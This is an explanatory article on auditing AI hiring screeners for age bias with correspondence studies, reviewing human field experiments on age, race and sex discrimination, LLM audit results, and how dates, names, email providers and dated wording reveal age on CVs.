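# Auditing AI hiring systems for age bias with correspondence studies

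## What is a correspondence study, and what would it test in an AI screener?

A correspondence study is a field experiment on discrimination. Researchers send real employers job applications from fictitious people that are alike except for one trait, such as race, sex or age, and compare the replies. Two such applications for the same job make a matched pair. The usual measure is the callback, a positive first response such as an invitation to interview. *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination* (Neumark, 2018) traces the method back to 1970 and describes it as the dominant kind of field experiment on hiring discrimination.

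In the last few years, researchers have started running the same experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because employers now use these models to sift CVs. A language-model screener is any system in which such a model scores, ranks, retrieves or rejects job applications.

### The Boston and Chicago experiment

The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known correspondence study between July 2001 and May 2002, and reported it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent close to 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs.

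The researchers began with real CVs from two job sites and removed the names and contact details. To avoid impersonating anyone, they used Boston CVs in Chicago and Chicago CVs in Boston, replacing schools and employers with ones from the new city. They also sorted the CVs into a stronger and a weaker group, and made small additions to the stronger ones, such as a certificate or a foreign language.

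The researchers then used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that were far more common in one race than the other, and asked people in public places around Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American by frequency but which many people didn't perceive that way.

For most advertisements, the researchers chose four CVs that suited the job, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one CV of each strength and a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other. They then set up voicemail boxes for the fake applicants and waited for employers to call.

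Applications with white-sounding names got a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black applicants. For 83% of the advertisements, none of the fictitious applicants got a callback. Employers favoured the white applicants at 8.4% of the advertisements and the black applicants at 3.5%. We can't tell which group an employer prefers if it calls nobody, which is a large part of why these studies need so many applications.

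### Why a random name supports a causal claim

Random assignment of names keeps differences in CV quality from biasing the 3.2-point gap. The same CV went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so schooling, work history, typeface and postal address differ between the two groups only by chance. A significance test checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain the gap.

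Neumark writes the comparison as a regression:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta B + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the employer's response, $B$ is 1 for a black applicant and 0 for a white one, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the response. In ordinary labour-market data, $\varepsilon$ is correlated with $B$ because the groups differ in unrecorded ways. Assigning $B$ at random makes the two uncorrelated, so the difference in callback rates estimates $\beta$.

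In a basic correspondence study, $\beta$ measures the combined effect of two kinds of discrimination. An employer may dislike hiring from a group (taste discrimination), or may guess that its members are on average worse at something the CV leaves out (statistical discrimination). Both lower the callback rate, and the study can't separate them.

The signal can also mislead, because a name like Latoya might suggest a poor background as well as a race, and an employer might be reacting to the poverty. To check this, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked at the share of babies given each name whose mothers had finished high school. If class were driving the gap, names with better-educated mothers should have done better. Within each of the four combinations of race and sex, those names tended to do worse, though none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

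### Why not send actors, or compare real applicants?

Researchers could send people instead. In what economists call an audit study, trained testers, sometimes actors, go to interviews with similar CVs and similar manners. (In AI policy, an "audit" is any check of a system for bias or other faults.) Testers can get job offers, which paper applicants can't. But no two testers are exactly alike. Neumark repeats a complaint that the Hispanic testers at one site of a well-known American audit had facial hair. Testers also know what the study is for. Their training in that same audit included a discussion of how pervasive discrimination is, and a tester might then interview a little worse, or a little more warily. Sending people is also expensive, so these audits collected hundreds of observations, while Bertrand and Mullainathan collected thousands.

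A correspondence study uses only written applications, so it can't measure discrimination after the callback. That may exclude little of the discrimination, since Neumark cites International Labour Organization audits of ethnic discrimination in which around 90% of it happened when employers chose whom to interview.

Another obvious approach is to compare how real applicants fare, but employers see things about applicants that researchers don't, so a gap between groups might reflect qualifications missing from the dataset. Having all the paperwork doesn't fully solve this. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When 4 or higher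 counted, white applicants did better, and at 3 or higher the groups were about level. These estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones would not have settled whether a gap reflected bias, because the groups may have differed in how well they suited the jobs.

One correspondence study of AI models made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, changing only names, pronouns and similar details. Across the eight models tested, women scored moderately higher than men, and minority applicants generally scored moderately higher than white ones. Because each application's versions had the same qualifications, differences in qualifications could not explain the gaps.

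### Where the model sits, and what counts as a callback

Testing a model instead of an employer is much cheaper, because the auditor doesn't have to answer job advertisements or check voicemail. But the outcome is harder to measure. Callbacks from recruiters are easy to count, whereas a model may produce a number, a list, a paragraph or a database row, and the auditor has to work out which part of that output could keep an applicant from getting the job.

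The closest copy of the field design asks the model for a yes-or-no decision, with a yes counting as a callback. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, instructed fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 matched pairs of applicants who differed only in name, for about 6,000 real entry-level postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced only one applicant in 1,396 of those pairs. Only these pairs, called discordant, contribute to the gap. The applicant with the white name advanced in 953 of them and the applicant with the black name in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Every model released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of black names, so a result for one model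 can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

A model may only extract fields from a CV, such as employers, dates, degrees and skills, which the employer's own software then filters. The model itself rejects nobody, so a callback here means that the extracted record passes the filter. An auditor can also compare the fields directly, since two CVs that differ only in the name should yield the same degrees and years of experience.

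A model that scores CVs against a job description, as in the Texas experiment, produces callbacks only once someone sets a cut-off. The auditor can compare the average scores of the older and younger applicants in the pairs, which uses more of the data than a yes or no. But the size of the average gap doesn't show how many decisions it changes. A tiny gap can change many if half the applicants score close to the cut-off, while a larger one may change none if nearly everyone clears it.

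Some firms use models for retrieval, which works more like a search engine. An embedding model turns the job posting and each CV into a long list of numbers, and the software ranks the CVs by how closely their numbers match the posting's. The top few go forward, so a place in the top five, or the top hundred, is the equivalent of a callback. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval and one other use, based on interviews with several corporations that use language models in hiring. The researchers took the CVs that made the top five, changed the name to suggest another race or sex, and checked whether each CV stayed in the top five. On average, nearly 46% did not.

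The researchers also ran controls in which they swapped a name for another from the same race and sex, added ten typing errors, or replaced the line breaks with spaces. Some of these changes moved the rankings about as much as the demographic ones did. An auditor who changed only the trait under test would have mistaken the system's general sensitivity to small changes for bias. A paired test of a retrieval system therefore needs a second kind of pair, which differs in something that shouldn't matter, to show how much the rankings move anyway. The test also needs to record the direction of each change, because the number of CVs that fell out of the top five doesn't by itself show which group lost.

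When a model ranks a shortlist, it compares applicants with each other. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, showed models two CVs at a time and let them pick one or abstain. Being picked counts as the callback. If the applicants are equally qualified, the model should abstain, and if the system forces a choice, each group should win about half the time. They also built pairs in which one applicant was plainly better, by adding or removing qualifications listed in the job description. This is a useful addition to the classic design, because a screener that chose at random would pass the half-and-half test and still be useless. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better CV in 96% of these unequal pairs, and many of the other models did worse.

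The written summary, the second use that Seshadri and colleagues studied, is the hardest case for a correspondence study. The model writes a paragraph about the applicant, but a recruiter reads it and makes the decision, so the model's output contains no callback to count. The researchers instead measured how easy the text was to read, how long it took to read, how positive and how subjective the wording was, and how favourably it portrayed the person. A separate exercise with HR staff suggested that these measures track what such readers prefer. Changing the race that a name suggested produced significant differences in about 17% of the comparisons for the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, while changing the sex produced almost none in any model. The test didn't measure interview decisions, though. To find out whether the differences would affect them, an auditor would have to give the summaries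 to recruiters and count the invitations.

### What the test can miss

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral, whether or not anyone intended it.

A name swap is well suited to finding the first but can miss the second. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a screener that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. It would pass a name-swap test but could still give one group lower scores because of other details in the CV that correlate with race or sex. When they removed names and pronouns from their real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed.

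### Why age is harder

Bertrand and Mullainathan could change an applicant's apparent race by changing only the name on the CV. Age seems to have an equally simple cue, the year of graduation. Two applicants aged 31 and 61 in 2026 who both finished school at 18 would list 2013 and 1983 on their CVs.

But the older applicant has thirty more years to account for. Filling those years with relevant jobs gives the two applicants different qualifications, and leaving them empty creates a gap in the CV that would worry a recruiter. Neumark, Burn and Button (2017), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, point out that earlier age studies had mostly followed the method used for race and sex, making applicants identical except for age, and that differences in experience make this method a problem.

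In their study of names, Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that one more year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points for applicants with around eight years of experience. By that estimate, a white name was worth about eight extra years. The effect of a thirty-year difference in experience could easily outweigh a gap of that size. An auditor can't correct for it by multiplying 0.4 by thirty and subtracting the result, because Bertrand and Mullainathan also estimated that each extra year helps less as the years add up.

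Castleman and colleagues assume that everything about a candidate is either relevant or irrelevant to the job, never both. A first name fits that scheme easily. They count years of experience as relevant and demographic traits as irrelevant, but the employment dates on an older applicant's CV reveal both experience and age.

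## What have correspondence studies found about employers and older applicants?

Economists have run correspondence studies on age despite the difficulty of matching experience across ages, and the large ones find that employers call back older applicants less often than younger ones. The size of the gap varies a lot, partly because the studies compare different ages in different jobs, and some include only women. An auditor who finds that a language model prefers a 31-year-old to a 61-year-old therefore needs figures for similar ages and jobs to compare the model with human recruiters.

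### Three large experiments

Lahey (2005), in *Age, Women, and Hiring*, sent pairs of CVs to 3,996 firms around Boston, Massachusetts, and St. Petersburg, Florida. The applicants were women aged 35, 45, 50, 55 or 62, and employers could work out their ages from the year they finished high school. The jobs were entry-level and required at most a year of education and experience combined.

Lahey treated the 35- and 45-year-olds as younger and the rest as older. The younger women were 42% more likely to get an interview offer in Massachusetts and 46% more likely in Florida, so the older women got about 30% fewer offers. In Massachusetts, a younger woman had to send 19 applications for each interview and an older woman 27. The gap was smaller, at 18 to 19%, for replies that sounded positive but didn't offer an interview, such as a request to call back. Lahey suspects that some of those requests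 would have led to rejections.

These estimates are imprecise because only 4 to 5% of applications led to an interview offer. Lahey compared the extremes of the two groups' confidence intervals and found that the younger women's interview rate could be anywhere from equal to the older women's to more than double it.

Neumark, Burn and Button's American experiment was much bigger. They sent more than 40,000 applications for administrative, retail, security and janitorial jobs from fictitious people aged about 30, 50 and 65. For administrative jobs, where all the applicants were women, employers called back about 14% of the youngest group, 10% of the middle group and under 8% of the oldest. In retail, the callback rate for the oldest women was about a third lower than for the youngest, and the gap for men was a little smaller. The evidence of age discrimination held up well for women, especially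 those close to retirement age, but became considerably weaker for men once the researchers corrected for differences between applicants that a CV doesn't show.

Most age studies compare two or three age groups, so we learn little from them about the ages in between. Carlsson and Eriksson (2017), in *The effect of age and gender on labor demand*, gave each fictitious applicant a random age from 35 to 70. Between August 2015 and March 2016 they sent 6,066 applications to 2,022 employers in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö, three to each employer. The seven occupations included cleaners, chefs, truck drivers and administrative assistants. Both the cover letter and the CV stated the applicant's age, as is common in Sweden.

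In Carlsson and Eriksson's study, 8.7% of the applications got a callback, and each extra year of age lowered the chance by about 0.5 percentage points. Close to retirement age, the callback rate was only 2 or 3%. Being out of work for a year or more lowered the chance by 1.8 points, about the same as being four years older. Carlsson and Eriksson tried three ways of filling the older applicants' extra years, and the effect of age was similar in all of them.

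### Where the gap is largest

Carlsson and Eriksson also divided their applicants into four age bands of nine years each. The table shows how many percentage points the callback rate fell from each band to the next.

| Change in age band | All applicants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–43 to 44–52 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| 44–52 to 53–61 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 53–61 to 62–70 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

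Callback rates drop most in percentage points when applicants reach their mid-40s, partly because the rates start higher. This is well before 54, the age at which Swedish employers in the researchers' survey began to consider a worker old. Working back from the average of 8.7% gives callback rates of very roughly 17%, 9%, 6% and 3% for the four age bands. Each step removes about 40 to 50% of the remaining callbacks, so the proportional decline is fairly steady from the late 30s to retirement.

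The pattern is similar across occupations. Each extra year of age lowered the callback rate by 0.83 percentage points for truck drivers and 0.78 for chefs, but only 0.22 for retail workers. Employers also called back truck drivers (17%) and chefs (16%) much more often than retail workers (4%). Relative to each occupation's average callback rate, the drop was between about 5 and 8% per year of age in all seven occupations, and it was largest for waiting staff. An auditor could reach a different verdict by comparing a model with these employers in percentage points rather than in ratios, so it's worth reporting both.

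Women's callback rate fell by 0.57 percentage points with each year of age, and men's fell by 0.38. At 35, women's rate was 4.8 points higher than men's, and by retirement age the two were about equal. The difference between the declines was statistically significant only in administrative work and cleaning, the two most female-dominated occupations. Employers hiring for those jobs preferred 35-year-old women to 35-year-old men, by 11.8 points for administrative assistants and 16.7 for cleaners, and the preference faded as the applicants got older. Among men applying for administrative and retail jobs, the age effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

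The age effect was about the same in firms with mostly male and mostly female staff, and with male and female recruiters. Female recruiters did prefer female applicants, while male recruiters showed no clear preference for either sex.

### The pooled estimate

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), a meta-analysis that combined the results of nearly all recent correspondence experiments, found that older applicants were on average 34% less likely to get a positive response. In Europe they received about half as many positive responses as younger applicants.

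These penalties are at least as large as the average penalty for ethnicity, which researchers have studied much more often. Some ethnic groups do worse than that average. According to IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent get 41% fewer callbacks than majority applicants.

The 34% figure is a poor benchmark for any particular audit because the pooled studies didn't all compare the same ages. In the Swedish experiment above, which used one set of employers, applicants aged 44 to 52 got about 45% fewer callbacks than those aged 35 to 43, and applicants aged 62 to 70 got about 80% fewer, by my rough reconstruction of the callback rates. A model that advances 61-year-olds 34% less often than 31-year-olds might therefore be showing less age bias than the human recruiters it replaced.

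### What the experiments leave out

Correspondence studies mostly cover jobs that a researcher can apply for with a standard CV. Carlsson and Eriksson left out occupations that require a university degree, partly because employers might search for the applicants on LinkedIn and not find them. They also had to leave out health care and teaching, since public employers in Sweden mostly use web forms that ask for a social security number. Lahey studied only entry-level jobs. She included only women because an employer might take a gap in a man's CV as a sign of prison or long unemployment.

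In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to American employers in 2016 and 2017, but all of the applicants were new graduates, so there is no age comparison. Gaps by race and sex were widest in management and in other jobs where employers have to judge analytical and social skills from the CV. Whether the age gap is also wider in such jobs is an open question, and the best evidence comes from real applications in China.

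### Fourteen million real applications

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Years, Hidden Bias*, analysed about 14 million applications to roughly 450,000 job adverts on Liepin, a Chinese recruitment site that caters mainly to well-educated, well-paid workers in big cities. The applicants were real people, so unrecorded differences between them may have affected the results.

Liepin's design makes this less of a problem than usual. A recruiter first sees a summary card with the applicant's name, sex, age, location, education, years of experience, job title and current employer, then decides whether to open the full CV. After that, the recruiter decides whether to save the application or mark it as suitable, which the researchers count as a callback. Because the site generates both the card and the CV from the applicant's profile, the researchers could observe nearly everything the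 recruiter saw.

One study compared applicants for the same job who were one year apart in age, controlling for the information on the screen. Between ages 31 and 50, each extra year lowered the chance that a recruiter would open the CV by 0.51 percentage points, a relative drop of 1.47%. Once a recruiter had opened the CV, each extra year lowered the chance of a callback by 0.37 percentage points, a relative drop of 1.66%. If the two effects multiply, an applicant loses about 3% of their callbacks for each year of age, and about a quarter over ten years. Callbacks fell much more steeply with age in the Swedish study, though the two studies adjust for experience and define callbacks differently.

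The decline also starts at a younger age. Before the researchers adjusted for experience and other qualifications, the chance of having a CV opened rose slightly up to 30 and then dropped sharply, and a 38-year-old did worse than a 25-year-old. Neither Lahey's experiment nor Carlsson and Eriksson's could have detected a decline that begins at 30, because Lahey would have put a 38-year-old with the younger applicants and Carlsson and Eriksson's sample begins at 35.

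Recruiters were 3.2% less likely to open a 40-year-old's CV than a 39-year-old's, and 4.7% less likely to open a 50-year-old's than a 49-year-old's. These drops are two to three times the usual decline for each additional year of age.

The researchers ran two checks, and both gave results consistent with the main ones. The first kept only applicants whose summary cards were identical apart from age. The second followed the same person's applications over a 30-day window in which their age went up by a year. The second check is particularly convincing because very little else about a person changes in a month.

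The age penalty on Liepin was stronger in jobs that asked for less education or experience, and in jobs without managerial duties. This is roughly the opposite of what Braun and colleagues found for race and sex. The Liepin result comes from a different country and method, so it can't settle how an American employer would treat a 55-year-old applying for a management post.

Correspondence studies send applications to employers whether or not an older person would have applied, so they measure how employers treat older applicants on average. Real older job seekers try to avoid the employers most likely to reject them. The Liepin data reflect this avoidance, so they are closer to the discrimination people actually encounter, and they still show an age penalty.

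### Why employers do it

Researchers disagree about the reasons for the gap. Lahey looked for signs that employers, staff or customers disliked older people, for example by checking whether the gap was smaller in areas with more older workers, but found few. She thought statistical discrimination was more likely, but her attempts to counter employers' beliefs about older workers mostly failed. Adding a line saying the applicant was flexible or willing to embrace change, if anything, hurt the older women in Massachusetts.

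The Swedish survey also points to beliefs about aging as an explanation. The 1,344 recruiters who answered thought that the ability to learn new tasks, adaptability and ambition decline with age. Only about a third of the recruiters contacted took part, and people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they dislike older colleagues.

Yu and colleagues conclude that dislike of older applicants explains much of the gap on Liepin, because a recruiter has little reason to believe that a 40-year-old is less capable than an otherwise identical 39-year-old. I don't think the jumps at 40 and 50 show this. A recruiter who believes that people "in their forties" are slow to learn, and uses 40 as a crude cut-off, would produce the same jump without disliking older applicants.

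### The wording of job adverts

Some age bias appears in job adverts, before anyone applies. The most blatant adverts cap experience. One, for a legal job in the United States, asked for three to seven years and no more than seven. Others use less explicit phrases that still bring age stereotypes to mind.

In *Older Workers Need Not Apply*, Burn, Button and colleagues used machine learning to score how closely phrases in job adverts resembled common stereotypes about older workers. Neumark, Burn and Button had already answered the same adverts with fictitious CVs, so the team could check whether the scores predicted a larger gap in callbacks. Stereotypes about health, personality and skill all predicted the gap for men, but only those about personality did for women, even though the evidence of a callback gap is stronger for women.

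This suggests that an auditor could use the text of an advert to find the employers, or the prompts given to a screening model, that most need testing. It doesn't prove that the wording reflects an employer's prejudice. Nobody assigned the phrases at random, and an advert may mention heavy lifting because the job involves it.

A correspondence study can't show whether phrases related to age stereotypes in job adverts deter older people from applying, because its applicants are fictitious. For *Help Really Wanted?* (2022), Burn, Firoozi and colleagues instead posted their own adverts for administrative, retail and security jobs and recorded which real people applied. They randomly chose some of the adverts to include phrases, taken from real adverts, that related to stereotypes about communication skills, physical ability or technology. Adverts with one phrase for each of the three stereotypes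 attracted applicants who were 2.5 years younger on average, and a smaller share of applicants were over 40.

The researchers compared this result with the callback gap in the earlier experiment and estimated that discouraging older people from applying could reduce their hiring nearly as much as rejecting them does. They caution that the estimate depends on the conditions of the two experiments and may not hold across the labour market.

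This kind of deterrence is also invisible in an employer's own figures. Suppose 100 older people would have applied for a job, but the advert puts off half of them, and the employer then hires 10% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones. The hiring rates are equal, but the employer has hired five older people instead of ten. A correspondence study of that employer, or of its screening software, would find no gap.

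Many employers in China can still openly state an age limit, so researchers can see how the most direct wording affects who applies. *Too Old to Apply for a Job?*, a summary by the Berlin research institute RFBerlin of work by the economists Luo, Zhang and Zhang, covers nearly 7.7 million adverts on a large job board. Nearly half stated an age range, and around 80% of those ruled out people over 40. Adverts with a maximum age of 40 or below drew more applicants aged 23 or under and fewer aged 27 or over. Even people aged 27 to 30, most of whom were young enough to qualify, applied less often.

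## Which details of a CV reveal age to a language model?

To test a model for age bias, an auditor needs one CV that reads like a 31-year-old's and another that reads like a 61-year-old's. Carlsson and Eriksson could state the age, because Swedish applicants often do. American applicants usually leave it out, so a model has to infer it from other details. Nearly all of these details also carry information about skill, class or seniority, so the auditor needs cues that change the apparent age and as little else as possible.

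### Dates and years of experience

A birth date is the strongest cue and the easiest to vary, since the auditor changes only the year. Derous and Decoster (2017), in *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes*, describe birth dates as common on CVs in many Western European countries. A birth date would look odd on an American CV, and a model might infer from it that the applicant comes from abroad.

The year an applicant finished high school gives a close estimate of their age, because most people finish at about 18. The year of a university degree is less reliable, since some people graduate at 40. Either date also shows how recent the applicant's training is, which matters in a field like nursing. Auditors can easily change a graduation year, but the rest of the CV then has to fit it.

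The date of the first job sets a minimum age. An applicant whose first job began in 1987 is at least 55, assuming they didn't start work before 16. But many older people list only their last ten or fifteen years of work, so a CV that starts in 2012 could belong to a 30-year-old or a 60-year-old. A claim of "30 years' experience" also sets a minimum age, of about 46. Total experience is the worst cue for isolating the effect of age, because employers also look for experience.

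A career break is only weak evidence of age. It may suggest children, illness or unemployment, and in Carlsson and Eriksson's study, applicants of any age got fewer callbacks after a year out of work. An auditor should therefore give both applicants in a pair the same break, equally long ago, or give neither a break. To measure the effect of a break, the auditor can add one to both CVs in a random half of the pairs.

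### First names and birth records

Fashions in baby names change, so a first name is evidence of when its owner was born. *How to Tell Someone's Age When All You Know Is Their Name* (Silver and McCann, 2014) shows how to do this with American records. The government publishes how many babies received each name each year. Life tables, such as the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, show how many people out of 100,000 survive to each age. Multiplying the number of babies given a name in a particular year by the share of people born that year who are still alive gives the number of living people with that name from that birth year.

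Take Lisa, the most popular name for girls born in 1965, who are now about 61. The Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1960s* lists 496,983 of them for that decade, and the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1970s* lists another 228,687. Together these make up three quarters of the 970,012 Lisas ever recorded, a total that comes from Name Almanac's *Lisa* (2026), a web page that runs the whole calculation for this name. If $N_y$ is the number of Lisas born in year $y$ and $s_y$ is the share of them still alive, the chance that a living Lisa was born in that year is

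$$P(y \mid \text{Lisa}) = \frac{N_y\, s_y}{\sum_t N_t\, s_t}$$

In 1965, 60,271 girls were named Lisa. About 90% of all recorded Lisas are still alive, and applying that rate to 1965 gives about 54,000 people, or 6% of the 871,000 living Lisas. The same calculation for every birth year gives a median age of 58, with half of living Lisas between 51 and 63. About 86% were born in 1980 or earlier.

The method is fairly accurate, since the 2020 Census counted 864,260 Lisas, 4% fewer than the calculation predicts for that date. The method omits people born abroad and assumes that Lisas die at the same rate as other women. Some living Lisas have retired, so the typical Lisa applying for a job is probably a little younger than 58.

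Many names are much less informative about age. In 2014, half of living Josephs were between 21 and 56. Violet is even less informative. The median Violet was 47, but only about 4% were within five years of that age, because most were either old women or small girls.

People also misjudge age from first names. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 Americans to guess people's ages from their first names, using 228 names in all. On average, they guessed that Lisa was 38, but the median living Lisa was about 52. They also underestimated the ages of people with names that have been popular for a long time, such as Anna and Catherine.

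Names that sounded older were also more likely to sound white. Leroy was the only clearly Black-sounding name that participants judged to be over 40. Johfre also found that the Black-sounding names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment seemed significantly younger than the white-sounding ones. Participants put Keisha at 27 and Anne at 51. The work histories on those CVs presumably reduced the names' effect on perceived age, but an auditor who swaps names to change age can easily change perceived race as well. It's safer to pick names that match on race and sex, such as Emma (late 20s) and Barbara (53), and to use several for each age group.

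A language model learns about names from text, so its guess at a Lisa's age might match either birth records or the popular impression. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, found that six models' choices of candidate followed the perceived ages more closely than the real ones. Auditors can therefore use birth records to shortlist names, but they then have to test those names on the model they are auditing.

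### Email addresses, old software and dated wording

The remaining cues are weaker, and there's little evidence on how strongly models respond to them.

An AOL email address suggests that the applicant went online in the 1990s, but also that they may be slow to adopt new technology. The auditor can change only the provider and keep the part before the @ sign the same. That part can also reveal age if it contains a birth year, as in "lisa1965".

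Listing Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program that lost out to Excel in the 1990s, suggests that an applicant was working by then. It also makes the applicant's skills look outdated, which an employer could reasonably care about. One fix is to list the same current software on both CVs, then add Lotus 1-2-3 to one and an equally useless newer program to the other. The lists then have the same length, and neither applicant has an extra skill that the job needs.

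Renamed institutions allow a cleaner test of age bias. Trenton State College became The College of New Jersey in 1996, so a graduate who writes the old name is probably 50 or older. Swapping the names changes little except the apparent age, because the college is the same. The test works only if the model has learned about the renaming. An auditor can make a similar swap with job titles, such as "personnel officer" for "HR officer", while keeping the duties identical. The old title may also sound more junior, so the auditor should check what level of seniority the model infers from it.

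Layout reveals less about age to a model than to a recruiter if the employer's software first converts each CV to plain text, which removes typefaces and margins. The conversion preserves the document's length and lines such as "References available on request".

Phrasing is harder to control. Derous and Decoster cite research in which people associated rapid decision-making with younger people and understanding others' views with older people. Wording also signals seniority. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Cohen, Shani and colleagues (2025) combined real CVs with invented ones that presented the same candidate in plain, modest and boastful versions. GPT-4 sorted the CVs into junior, mid-level and senior with 78.6% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for a simple method based on word frequencies and 90.6% for a smaller model trained for the task. The boastful versions had grander job titles and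 sometimes longer jobs, so tone wasn't the only clue. Seniority is different from age, but an auditor who rewrites a CV to sound older may well make the applicant seem more senior too.

### Asking the model how old the applicant is

An auditor can check whether a cue reveals age to the model by giving it the CV and asking for the applicant's age, with "can't tell" allowed as an answer. The question has to go in a separate call from the scoring, because a model that has just estimated an age might use it in the score, and the audit would then cause the bias it is meant to measure.

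If the intended ages are 31 and 61 and the model's average estimates are 35 and 55, the cues worked, but the estimated gap is 20 years instead of 30. Any difference in scores should then be attributed to a 20-year gap. It also helps to ask the model to estimate age from a CV with no age cues, to learn its default guess.

A check like this can succeed for one group and fail for another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) signalled race or ethnicity with names, affiliations and languages, then asked four models to identify the group. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5% of answers, but Native American applicants in only 48% and white applicants in 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. An age audit could have the same trouble with younger applicants if a CV without dated details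 doesn't suggest a particular age.

The check should also test each cue alone, because when a CV contains a strong cue, a correct answer doesn't show that the model noticed the weak ones. For example, a model may infer that an applicant is 61 from a graduation date of 1983 but infer nothing from an AOL address. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether nine open-weight models could identify an applicant's demographic group from CVs with cues of different strengths. Every model was right every time with the strongest cues, but with the faintest, the share identified correctly ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

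Passing the check shows that the model can work out the age when asked, but not that age affected the score. The model may not infer an age when scoring, or the cue may affect the score through something other than age.

Derous and Decoster's experiment with human recruiters illustrates the second problem. They asked 610 HR professionals to rate four equally qualified men for a project manager job. The CVs combined a young-sounding or old-sounding name (Jens and Niels, or Frans and Fons) with modern or old-fashioned hobbies, such as snowboarding or keeping pigeons. The recruiters also rated how old each cue seemed, from 1 (very young) to 5 (very old). The young names averaged 2.07 and the old names 4.00, while the modern hobbies averaged 1.96 and the old-fashioned ones 4.09, so names and hobbies signalled age about equally well.

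An old-sounding name lowered the average job rating by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while old-fashioned hobbies lowered it by about 0.40. If only perceived age mattered, the two penalties should have been similar. The modern hobbies included Scouts and rescue work, and recruiters may have liked what these suggested about fitness or character. A language model could likewise guess from pigeon keeping that an applicant is 61, but rate him lower because of the hobby rather than his age.

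A model that fails the check may still be biased against older applicants. It might answer "can't tell" but give a lower score to the CV that lists Lotus 1-2-3.

Testing several ages gives better evidence. If scores fall steadily as the graduation year moves from 2013 to 2003, 1993 and 1983, and fall by similar amounts when a different cue conveys the same ages, age is the most likely explanation.

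### Splitting a bundle of cues

Most realistic CVs contain several age cues at once. An auditor can separate their effects with a factorial design, varying each cue independently and testing all the combinations.

In a November 2026 study mainly about sex and race, Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymised CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in the identity header (name, title and pronouns) and in some descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each applicant, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by about 1 to 2.8%.

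The header and the wording had changed together, so either could have caused the gap. The researchers therefore took 300 of the CVs and added the two missing combinations, a male header with female-coded wording and a female header with male-coded wording. Let $S_{MF}$ be the average salary for a male header with female-coded wording, and so on. Then

$$\text{header effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{MM}-S_{FM})+(S_{MF}-S_{FF})\right]$$

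$$\text{wording effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{MM}-S_{MF})+(S_{FM}-S_{FF})\right]$$

The two effects add up to $S_{MM}-S_{FF}$, the original gap between the male and female versions. The table shows the results for the regular recruiter role in the four models that took part, as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions.

| Model | Male header | Male-coded wording | Both |
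|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |

The header accounted for 59% of the gap in DeepSeek, 36% in Llama and 32% in Mistral, though 300 CVs are too few to estimate these shares precisely. In the senior role, the header had a significant effect only in Llama. Male-coded wording raised the salary in every model and in both roles.

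The GPT-4o-mini results also show that passing a perception check is weak evidence that a detail affects a model's decisions. The header contained "Mr." or "Mrs." and the matching pronouns, so the applicant's sex was hard to miss, yet changing the header had no detectable effect on the salary. A model's written explanations aren't a reliable guide either. In the regular recruiter role, the header changed the salaries from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral but had no detectable effect on how warm or assertive the applicant sounded in the models' written recommendations.

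For age, the graduation year could take the place of the header, and dated wording and software could take the place of the descriptions. All four CVs would list the same recent jobs. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

| | Current wording and software | Dated wording and software |
|---|---|---|
| Left school in 2013 | 70 | 67 |
| Left school in 1983 | 66 | 60 |

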